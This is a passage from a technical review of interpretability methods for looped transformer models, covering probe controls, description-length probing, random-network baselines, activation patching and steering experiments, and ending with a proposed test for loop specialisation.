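The loops all do exactly the same thing, yet a linear probe can tell them apart. If $u = c/\|c\|$ is the direction of $c$, the component of the state in that direction is

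$$u \cdot h_t = u \cdot h_0 + t \|c\| ,$$

which grows by $\|c\|$ at every loop. As long as $u \cdot h_0$ varies little from text to text, the probe can read off $t$. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A probe that picks the nearest loop then identifies a middle loop correctly 95 percent of the time if $\|c\| = 4\sigma$, and 99.7 percent of the time if $\|c\| = 6\sigma$. A probe may do even better with another direction. If the starting states don't vary at all in some direction, and $c$ has a component there, accuracy can reach 100 percent.

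So a probe can decode the loop number perfectly even though no loop has a role of its own and nothing in the block uses the number. Similarly, since $h_0 = h_t - tc$, a linear probe at loop 3 can recover any property that a linear probe could recover from the starting state $h_0$, even though loop 3 did nothing to put it there.

Training the probe on the updates $h_{t+1} - h_t$ would expose this case, because every update equals $c$ and no probe could beat chance. But success on the updates wouldn't show that the passes have different roles either, since a probe could distinguish the passes of Newton's method by the size of their updates alone.

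### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn to predict almost anything from states that identify the input. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers. They then gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. A probe can succeed on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its part-of-speech accuracy minus its control-task accuracy.

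| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder and barely reduced that accuracy.

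Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which gives the probe a shortcut. Loops could differ in the same way. If probe accuracy falls slightly from loop 1 to loop 4, the only change may be that the input word has become harder to identify from the state.

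The obvious shortcut for a probe trained on states from several loops is the loop number. Suppose a model has the right answer on 10, 40, 70 and 90 percent of questions after loops 1 to 4, and a probe is trained to predict whether the model's answer is right after each loop. Using only the loop number, the probe can predict "no" for the first two loops and "yes" for the last two, and be right 77.5 percent of the time. Always predicting "yes" would be right 52.5 percent of the time.

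*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem with positions in a written chain of thought. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from the chain will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score above chance just by recognising position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link to individual states. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control. The average margins were 0.28 and 0.26 in the two models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The same controls would work for looped models, with loop number in place of position.

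### Counting the probe's effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure because it ignores how hard the probe had to work. They measure the effort as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch without using a model. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

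$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{batch } i+1) ,$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_1$ is the size of the first batch, $S$ is the number of batches, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $i$ batches gives to the labels in the next one. A label costs 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 90 percent and 5.6 bits if the probe gave it 2 percent. The message is therefore short when a few examples are enough to learn the property, and long when the probe has to memorise.

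Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's representation of each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random labels (%) | Message length, real / random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but encoding the random labels took a much longer message. A different code, which counts the probe's weights directly in the message length, gave the same ordering. Message length was also more stable than accuracy. Retraining the probe from another random starting point swapped the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, but their message lengths still differed clearly.

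This would be useful for comparing loops when accuracy is near its ceiling. If probes at loops 2 and 4 both reach 97 percent accuracy, but the message is half as long at loop 4, the property has become easier to extract.

### Was the information there already?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be weak. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a property and a hidden state, that is, how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the property. A trained probe gives a lower bound:

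$$I(y; h) \ge H(y) - H_q(y \mid h) ,$$

where $H(y)$ is the entropy of the property and $H_q$ is the probe's average prediction loss. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should always use the best probe available. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a good deal of memory.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another doubt about control tasks by questioning whether success on random labels is due only to the probe. Its probe, which prompts the model for the property, reached 74 percent accuracy on random labels and 94 percent on real ones. Ranked by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

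The information-theoretic view has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues point out themselves. Processing data can't add information about it, so BERT's hidden states contain no more information about grammar than the original sentence does. For a looped model without input injection, the same argument gives

$$I(y; h_{t+1}) \le I(y; h_t) \le I(y; x) .$$

Ouro's states across all tokens can't together contain more information about the answer after loop 4 than after loop 1. Probe accuracy can still rise, because a loop can make the answer easier to extract. A single token's vector can gain information through attention, but after that it may already identify all the text before it. Huginn's state starts from noise, so it can gain information from the injected input, but it can never contain more than the input does.

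A perfect probe would therefore be of little use for comparing loops, because it would measure the total amount of information, which is the wrong target. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should focus on ease of extraction. They leave that term for others to define, and message length is one reasonable definition.

They also propose a baseline that helps with information carried over from earlier. It compares the state with a simplified version of itself, $c(h)$, and measures the gain:

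$$G = I(y; h) - I(y; c(h)) .$$

In their experiments, $c$ removed the context and kept only the word. They compared multilingual BERT in 11 languages with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five languages. It provided more about grammatical relations in all 11, but by at most 12 percent. Some estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for the true values, so even the best of 50 trained probes could fall well short of the bound.

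The equivalent for a loop is to compare a probe on its state with a probe on the encoded input or on the state one loop earlier. If a probe on the encoded input already recovers $y$ with 90 percent accuracy and a probe after loop 3 reaches 92 percent, very little of that accuracy can be attributed to loop 3.

### What an untrained network gives

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis, deliberately without correcting for the thousands of comparisons it involved, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It lists studies in which probes, maps of important inputs, sparse autoencoders (which break hidden states into supposedly meaningful features) and even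 causal methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Its remedy is to run the complete analysis on randomised copies of the network as well. With $B$ copies, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the real network}}{B + 1} .$$

Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05. The paper applied this test to three probing results, with 100 copies each:

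- **Sentiment of film reviews in BERT.** Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Locations of place names in Pythia-160M, a small language model.** The copies kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in latitude and longitude, and random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. The trained layers improved on the random ones, significantly so by the end of the network, but much of the geography was in the word vectors from the start.

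The test measures how much the trained layers add, so a trained layer can have the property even if the test fails. According to the paper, much of the information about parts of speech is already in the word vectors and survives random layers.

Accuracy can understate what training adds to a representation. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. At layer 1, part-of-speech accuracy was only slightly lower with random weights (95.7 percent, down from 97.8), but the message needed to transmit the labels, given the representations, grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

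In a looped model, the matching baseline would keep the trained embeddings, randomise the shared block and run the usual number of loops. A probe for the loop number would probably succeed on that model too, because a random block also changes the state from loop to loop. Blayney and colleagues found that random blocks with input injection often settle at a fixed point. A probe score that changes over the first few loops and then levels off might therefore arise without any training of the block.

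### Encoded but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that can't help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One set trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help to separate the answers. A comparison set trained on the same number of ordinary examples. The researchers then probed both sets for the tense of new sentences, where guessing would score 50 percent.

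For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8 percent when tense was useless in training and 82.9 percent when it wasn't. The two scores were mostly just as close for other networks, and for whether the subject or object was singular.

Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent. They were still above chance and almost equal, so training on a task that ignores tense doesn't remove tense information.

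Another test used artificial strings of letters. The networks had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" at random in half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded it less, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason networks encode it. Large looped models have plenty of spare capacity, and most add each layer's result to the existing state instead of replacing it, so irrelevant properties could easily persist from loop to loop.

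### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing it. They trained a linear probe for the property on BERT's final hidden states, then multiplied the states by a projection $N$ with $WN = 0$, where $W$ holds the probe's weights. This deleted the directions the probe relied on, so it could no longer distinguish the labels. They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

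Deleting directions can lower a model's accuracy regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions. The intact model predicted 94 percent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words predicted without the property (%) | Words predicted without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
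| Parts of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe decoded the starts of phrases easily, scoring 26 points above the most-common-label baseline, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. For names, the probe scored only 7 points above the baseline, yet removing the information lowered word-prediction accuracy by 11 points. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removal hurt prediction. This is weak evidence because they tested only six properties, but the phrase results alone show that a network can encode a property without relying on it at the point tested.

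The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. As another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the deleted labels back and retrained its output layer. Performance recovered for the other five properties, but accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 74 percent, so the deletion had also removed other information.

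The phrase results also depend on the task. In these tests, the word to be predicted was visible in BERT's input. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase starts and phrase ends reduced performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for deleting random directions. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, and no longer needed them at the end.

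Other interventions have found properties that a network does use. Belinkov describes a 2018 study that adjusted a language model's states in the direction indicated by a probe for singular and plural. The model then did better on a test of subject-verb agreement.

The effect of removing a property is harder to interpret in a looped model because later loops can rebuild it, as Wang and Reid saw when they removed a single concept from Ouro's second loop. If a deletion does no harm, the model may not need the property, or the next loop may have rebuilt it. Probing again after that loop would distinguish the two.

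### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a successful intervention may not identify a single mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, two internal units $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting $B$ to 0 never changes the output, so $A$ alone seems to explain the behaviour. But setting $A$ to 0 never changes the output either, so $B$ alone seems to explain it too. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. Setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 resolves the ambiguity, because the output changes in both cases, which shows that both units are connected to it.

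Two loops could be redundant with each other. If loops 2 and 3 each write the answer to a separate part of the state, and the output head can read either, deleting one copy doesn't change the output. A researcher who tested the loops one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough to test every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of the network could reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and a single part often allowed several interpretations. Two different algorithms, tested as explanations of the network, both passed the standard causal test perfectly, each at several places in the network.

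Those are toy networks, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds the same problem in pretrained language models from three families. Different groups of neurons could each be enough to produce an answer, and this was more common when the model's confidence in that answer was low. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes other sources of redundancy, including "backup" attention heads that contribute more when a researcher disables the main ones.

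*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study that kept a network's task the same while varying the statistics of its inputs. The analysis identified different circuits (sets of components responsible for a behaviour) for different inputs, although the circuits carried out the same computation, which the study called "phantom specialisation". In a looped model, the input to the shared block changes at every loop, so an analysis of each loop could produce different circuits for the same reason. However, different circuits don't always carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports its own functional test, which found that its circuits were not interchangeable.

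### What a well-controlled probe can establish

Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that good controls allow relative claims about how easily one can extract a property. Comparisons between loops are relative claims. If the message length for $y$ falls sharply between loops 2 and 3 of a trained model, the probe has high selectivity, and a model with a randomised block shows no such fall, then during loop 3 the trained block made $y$, or a close correlate of it, easier to extract. This locates a step in the computation, although the block might have done the same to any state like the one that entered loop 3.

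Probing results have also guided the design of new models. According to Belinkov, findings that the lower layers of language models handle local structure and the higher layers global structure led to a question-answering model whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately. He finds few such examples, but this one is relevant here because researchers hope to find the same local/global distinction between loops.

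Ravichander and colleagues point out that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If someone claims that loop 1 computes which distant words belong together, a probe should be able to recover those pairs from the state after loop 1. If it can't, but the same kind of probe with the same amount of data succeeds after loop 4, then the method can detect the pairs, and the earlier failure is evidence against the claim. A linear probe's failure doesn't refute the claim, because the shared block is nonlinear and can read information in forms that a linear probe would miss. It would be stronger evidence if a larger probe failed too. The usual worry about powerful probes is that they learn the task themselves, which doesn't apply when the probe fails.

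## Do interventions show that attention decides what a loop computes?

A probe can find an answer in the hidden state without showing that any later loop uses it. Activation patching tests this more directly by copying an internal quantity from one run of a model into another and observing the effect on the output. Wu and colleagues patched attention patterns in looped models and found that this often changes which step the shared block takes. However, they first trained an extra layer to make the block take different steps on demand, so their result is weaker evidence about loops that run without intervention.

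### Walks at different speeds

In the eight-step graph walks described earlier, each of the ten nodes has one arrow going out and one coming in, and the input lists the arrows. Wu and colleagues trained many copies of their two-layer block from different random starting points, some with eight loops and others with six.

Five of the twelve eight-loop copies advanced one node per loop, judged by the most common readout over 5,120 test cases. Another advanced two nodes per loop, reached the answer early and stayed there. Most of the variation in speed is therefore between separately trained copies, but a single copy can also change speed, as when one six-loop copy advanced two nodes in each of loops 2 and 3, then one node in each of the last three loops.

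These readouts are an imperfect guide to the computation. In one copy, the prediction barely moved for five loops and then jumped seven nodes in the sixth. The block had probably been making progress during those five loops in a form that the output head couldn't decode.

### Steering a frozen block

To test whether the hidden state selects the next step, Wu and colleagues froze the six-loop copy that had changed speed and ran it for a seventh loop. Before that loop they inserted a small trained layer $J$:

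$$h_7 = F(J(h_6)) .$$

$J$ applies the same linear map, plus a constant shift, to each token's vector separately. It can't move information between tokens, so the frozen block $F$ has to look up the arrows in the graph. One version, $J_{\text{one}}$, was trained to make the extra loop advance one node past the eight-step answer, and another, $J_{\text{two}}$, to make it advance two.

On graphs not used in training, the seventh loop advanced exactly one node in 48.2 percent of cases without $J$ and in 99.6 percent with $J_{\text{one}}$. With $J_{\text{two}}$, it advanced two nodes in 98.2 percent of cases. The same weights can therefore advance either one or two nodes in a single loop, depending only on how the state was adjusted beforehand.

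### Where a head reads and what it finds there

A head's output is its attention pattern multiplied by its value vectors, $z = \alpha V$. Suppose we have two runs with different graphs. We can copy only the pattern from run 1 into run 2, so that the head reads from new places but finds run 2's own content there. Or we can copy the whole output, which brings run 1's content along with it:

$$z_{\text{pattern}} = \alpha_1 V_2, \qquad z_{\text{output}} = \alpha_1 V_1 .$$

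Suppose run 1 is at node C, and its graph contains the arrow C→D. Run 2 is at node A, and its graph contains A→B and C→E. The correct outputs are D for run 1 and B for run 2. Both inputs list the nodes in the same slots, so an attention pattern that points to C's entry in one graph also points to C's entry in the other.

| What the head in run 2 uses | Entry it reads | Expected answer | Graph models (%) | Ouro-2.6B (%) |
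|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1's pattern, run 2's values | C→E | E | 77.8 | 71.1 |
| Run 1's pattern and values | C→D | D | 80.9 | 93.8 |

The last two columns give the share of cases with the expected answer. The pattern result is the more striking one because neither run would have answered E by itself. Copying run 1's answer across would have given D, and merely damaging run 2 would have given no particular answer. In the graph models, one head in the second layer was enough to produce this effect. (The percentages there cover only cases in which both runs had worked correctly before the patch.)

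For the test on Ouro, Wu and colleagues rewrote the task as text. Ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" describe the transfers, and the task is to name who has the letter after a given number of steps. They lightly fine-tuned the model on questions with one to four steps and froze it. They then trained a $J$, which acts before loops 2, 3 and 4, using questions with one to eight steps. Every patching test used eight steps.

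The experiment patched 16 heads in three late layers of loop 4. Patching 16 other heads in those layers left the original answer unchanged in 251 of 256 cases, and patching only the values of the chosen heads left it unchanged in 221. Patching in attention patterns from loop 2 never produced E, so at loop 2 these heads were not yet attending to the right sentence.

The experiment shows that the pattern works as a pointer, but not that attention alone determined where it points. In the Ouro test, the two sets of transfers agree for seven steps from run 1's starting person and differ at the eighth. The copied pattern points to the sentence about whoever has the letter after seven steps, so earlier layers and loops had already identified that person, and attention carries their result to the output.

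### How much of the steering passes through attention?

Wu and colleagues next swapped attention patterns between a steered and an unsteered run on the same input. They patched all four second-layer heads at the answer position in the graph models, and they patched the same 16 heads as before in Ouro.

| Rest of the run | Attention patterns | Graph models correct (%) | Ouro correct (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
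| Unsteered | Unsteered | 39.2 | 0 |
| Unsteered | Steered | 61.6 | 248 |
| Steered | Unsteered | 68.1 | 0 |
| Steered | Steered | 99.7 | 251 |

With four such numbers, we can divide the effect of steering into parts, using a decomposition that Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply to activation patching. Let $Y(r, p)$ be the accuracy when the rest of the run is $r$ and the patterns are $p$, with $s$ for steered and $u$ for unsteered. Then

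$$Y(s,s) - Y(u,u) = \underbrace{Y(u,s) - Y(u,u)}_{\text{patterns alone}} + \underbrace{Y(s,u) - Y(u,u)}_{\text{everything else alone}} + I ,$$

where the interaction $I$ is whatever needs both at once. In the graph models, steering adds 60.5 points. Of these, 22.4 come from the patterns alone, 28.9 from everything else alone and 9.2 from the interaction. In Ouro, the patterns alone account for 248 of the 251 correct answers, everything else alone for none, and the interaction for 3.

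Nearly all of the effect in Ouro passes through 16 heads in the last loop, but in the graph models more than a third of the effect does not depend on the patched attention patterns. Some of that remainder could still involve attention, because the patching left out the first layer's heads and the other token positions.

The most direct test compared two runs that started from the same $h_6$, one steered with $J_{\text{one}}$ and the other with $J_{\text{two}}$. This time the patch covered every second-layer head at every position. Giving the one-step run the two-step run's attention patterns raised its share of two-step answers from 0.1 to 65.9 percent. The reverse patch raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5 to 78.5 percent. These are averages over three copies of the model. In the copy studied first, the shares rose to only 45.4 and 60.9 percent.

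This is good evidence that attention patterns help to determine which step the block takes.

### Can the map call up any step?

If $J$ could make the block do anything, its success would be weak evidence about what the block had learned. Wu and colleagues checked this with five pairs of eight-loop models. Both models in a pair started from the same weights and saw the same training data. Training scored one model only on the final answer and the other also on the position after every loop, which encouraged the second model to advance one node at a time.

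| Training scored | Ninth loop without $J$ | One step with $J$ (%) | Two steps with $J$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Stays at the answer | 66.5 | 50.5 |
| Every loop | Advances one node | 100.0 | 13.2 |

Models trained step by step were perfect at single steps but poor at double steps. Those trained only on the final answer were better at double steps in all five pairs. Therefore, when trained by the same method, $J$ reaches different steps depending on what the block learned, although a more flexible map might have reached others.

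Steering seems to repeat a step more reliably when the step matches the number of nodes a copy already advances per loop. Three of five six-loop copies advanced mainly two nodes per loop in their ordinary readouts. In those three, applying $J_{\text{two}}$ twice in a row succeeded in 85 to 98 percent of cases, while applying $J_{\text{one}}$ twice succeeded in 18 to 23 percent.

The contrast was even larger on a second text task, removing pairs of opposite words from a list. At depths beyond those in fine-tuning, Ouro with $J$ answered 98.0 percent of questions correctly when it was fine-tuned with only the final answer scored, and 7.8 percent when it was fine-tuned with every loop scored. This comparison uses one model fine-tuned each way.

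The column without $J$ shows what happens without steering. A model trained only on the final answer moves along the graph and then stops, using the same weights throughout. It might be switching between two behaviours, as in the pseudocode with two branches, but its state might equally have settled, which would also keep the answer the same.

### What the steering experiments leave open

Training $J$ shows what the shared weights can be made to do, but not that an ordinary run uses this ability to divide work between its loops. Every successful pattern patch involved at least one steered run, so none exchanged patterns between two loops of an ordinary run.

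Wu and colleagues selected the three copies for the patching experiments because their readouts showed both one-node and two-node advances. They picked the heads for their strong effects, then tested them on separate data to avoid inflating their scores. Because the copies and heads were selected this way, the results don't show how common either is. Ouro had been fine-tuned on the task, and no list survives of the graphs used, so some test graphs may have been among them.

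Control also fades quickly. Applying $J_{\text{one}}$ before each of two extra loops gave the right node in 93.6 percent of cases. Accuracy fell to 56.3 percent after three loops and to about 10 percent after eight, which is chance level for ten nodes. Other maps, trained for repeated use over 16 loops, were 97.4 percent accurate in loops 9 to 16 but 35.1 percent in loops 17 to 32. Steered states evidently drift towards states that the block can't handle.

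### Attention that moves while the step stays the same

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) study unsteered models in *Beyond the Training Horizon* and come to a different view of the loops. They treat attention maps only as descriptions of where information might flow, and check each map by decoding the hidden states and by intervening.

The models have three layers with two heads each. The input gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to apply the relations in order, as if following links in a database. Training inputs had at most 11 relations, and training scored only the final answer.

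In the first model, which has input injection and runs one loop per input token, the final position holds the current entity. One attention head at this position reads the first relation in the first loop, the second relation in the second loop, and so on. On inputs with 14 relations, the output head decoded the correct entity from the final position after every loop.

This head's attention distance shrinks across loops only because the model works through the list from left to right. Each loop performs the same operation, applying one relation to one entity. The final position is 14 places from the first relation and one place from the last, so the head attends 14 positions back in loop 1 and one position back in loop 14. Anyone who looked only at a plot of attention distance would wrongly conclude that the loops move from distant structure to local detail.

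Liang and colleagues confirmed the operation by replacing the state at the final position with the state from another example. The model then applied the original example's next relation to the other example's entity. It did so in 95.2 percent of cases at the 14th relation, three relations beyond the longest training input.

They also found that the model keeps its place by changing each relation token's state once it has used that relation. When they gave an unused 14th relation the state it would normally have two loops later, attention skipped to the next relation, and accuracy fell from 93.8 to 9.4 percent. Adding a single direction, estimated from earlier relations, restored accuracy to 93.8 percent. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

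Short-range attention drives this progress. When the researchers stopped each relation after the 11th from attending to the one before it, average accuracy in later loops fell from 84.0 to 0.6 percent. Accuracy in earlier loops fell only slightly, from 97.9 to 94.0 percent. The long-range head therefore depends on local heads in the same loops, so dividing the loops into long-range and local ones would miss how these heads work together.

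Models trained separately on two other tasks showed a similar organisation, but the evidence for one of the tasks was incomplete. Changing the token states there moved the attention as predicted, but the value decoded at that loop was still correct. Liang and colleagues also caution that replacing a whole state changes several properties at once, including the entity, its progress marker and other context.

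### Information that a later loop can't use

The second model in Liang and colleagues' study, which has no input injection, instead stores each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produced it. The active region advances one or two positions per loop. A recently computed entity can serve as the input for the next relation, but a few loops later it mostly can't.

To show this, they copied the state for the second entity to a later position and measured the probability the model gave the correct next entity. The probability was 0.650 with a fresh copy but only 0.038 with a copy taken five loops later. The output head still decoded the right entity from the older copy in 96.9 percent of cases. Adding the average difference between fresh and old states raised the probability to 0.698.

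This is a particularly clear case of information that is present but unusable. The block also treats the same content differently depending on a marker in the state, which is the kind of dependence functional specialisation would require. But the marker belongs to a token, not a loop. In any one loop, some tokens are active while others are finished or still waiting, so an average over tokens would mix them.

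Both models fail on much longer inputs. The first answered 100 percent of questions correctly with 11 relations, 70.3 percent with 19 and 1.6 percent with 29. In the longest inputs, its register had deteriorated. When Liang and colleagues replaced the register with the one from a shorter input that began the same way, accuracy on the 12th to 19th relations rose from 5.5 to 83.6 percent. The relation tokens were unchanged, so the block could still perform the step when it received a suitable state.

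### States the model would never produce

Patching can also give the right result for the wrong reason, in part because a patched state may be unlike any that the model produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that such states are common across several methods. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc even though both original states are in it.

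Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, or break the computation. The possibility of breaking the computation already complicated the attention restrictions in the two-state Sudoku model.

Pattern patches are milder than many interventions because the head's output is still a weighted average of the receiving run's own values. They can still create an unnatural combination, as in the A-to-E example, where one head reads C's entry while the rest of the state belongs to a run that is at A.

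A subtler risk is that patching along a single direction can make the output follow a variable the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, according to Grant and colleagues. As an invented example, let the state be $(x, d)$, where $x$ is 1 or −1 depending on the input. Later layers read only $d$, which is always 0 in normal runs. Suppose we patch along the diagonal $(1, 1)$, copying that component from a run with $x = 1$ into a run with $x = -1$. The state changes from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and the output changes because $d$ is now 1. The reverse patch makes $d$ equal to −1. In both cases, the output follows the $x$ of the run we copied from.

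An optimiser that searches for effective directions may well find one like this. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four ordinary language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then trained interventions to change a pronoun from "he" to "she" or the reverse. When a pathway worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of the successful interventions relied mainly on it.

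The problem looked much rarer in unmodified models, where at most 0.8 percent of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But Liu and Chen found that checking for out-of-range neurons can miss wrong-mechanism successes. The check caught 80 to 94 percent of them when the planted pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 percent when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. It also examined only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would not have detected a hidden pathway through attention.

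That gap matters for $J$, a trained intervention that acts largely through attention. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the states it produces resemble natural ones. The supervision experiment offers some reassurance, because $J$ succeeded at the steps each block had been trained to take and failed at others. A map that exploited arbitrary hidden pathways would probably not show that pattern.

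### Heads that compensate for one another

Other parts of a model can also compensate for a patch and hide its effect. GPT-2 small, an ordinary 12-layer language model, has a well-studied group of heads that identify which of two people a sentence refers to. Some are backup heads, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues show look unimportant when patched alone. Compensation can even make a small intervention more harmful than a large one. Disabling all 144 heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by less than disabling only the 26 in that group.

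The direction of a patch also matters. Patching a component from the intact run into a corrupted one measures that component's effect alone, while the reverse patch also includes its interaction with the rest of the model. The two directions ranked heads almost identically when the prompts differed by one word (a correlation of 0.996), but very differently in a larger GPT-2 on a task with less similar prompts (0.15). Interactions tend to grow as the two runs become less similar, so patches between loops with very different states would be the hardest to interpret.

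In a looped model, later loops can also compensate for an intervention, as Wang and Reid showed in Ouro. Wu and colleagues' patches largely avoid this problem because they act near the end of the last loop, where little computation remains to undo them. They therefore provide much less information about what attention does in earlier loops.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) points out another limit of testing one place at a time. A head that adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer might add more or less once an earlier head has changed. Single patches generally can't detect this, so both heads need to be patched together. When Kadu and colleagues did this for one connection in the same GPT-2 group, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6 percent, so the separate measurements were reliable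 there. In a looped model, the earlier head may be the same head one loop before, and the interaction could be much larger because the head's behaviour depends on the state.

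## How should a test for specialised loops be designed?

A difference between loops usually has several possible explanations, and each experiment so far leaves some of them open. The design proposed below combines methods from published studies to test whether the early loops of a four-loop language model handle distant text and the late loops handle nearby text. The main model copies the 410M SpiralFormer, including its default resolutions.

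### Four explanations for one curve

A rise in local attention mass from loop 1 to loop 4 could have several explanations. It may come from measuring the heads on a longer sequence, with no change in the heads themselves. The hidden state may be settling to a fixed point, with attention following it for the first few loops. The block may be applying the same routine to a state that earlier loops have changed, like the head that Liang and colleagues found working through a list from left to right. Or the loops may do different parts of the work.

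| Explanation | Raw statistic | After subtracting a null model | Attention pattern from another loop | State from another loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged head, changed resolution | Shifts with resolution | No shift | No effect at equal resolution | Same operation over a wider or narrower span |
| Settling to a fixed point | Shifts early, then levels off | Early shift remains | Smaller effect the nearer both loops are to the fixed point | Later loops return to the same fixed point |
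| Same routine, changed state | Can shift in any way | Shift remains | Same operation on a different item | Same operation on older or newer content |
| Division of work | Can shift in any way | Shift remains | Another loop's operation on the same item | Block switches to the other loop's operation |

The raw local mass does little to distinguish between the possible explanations, so we compare it with a null model that calculates what each head would score if it never changed. We record how the head spreads its attention weight over slot distances in loop 4, then calculate the local mass that the same spread would give with each earlier loop's window and sequence length. Subtracting that value from the measured local mass removes the effect of resolution, but the other three explanations remain possible.

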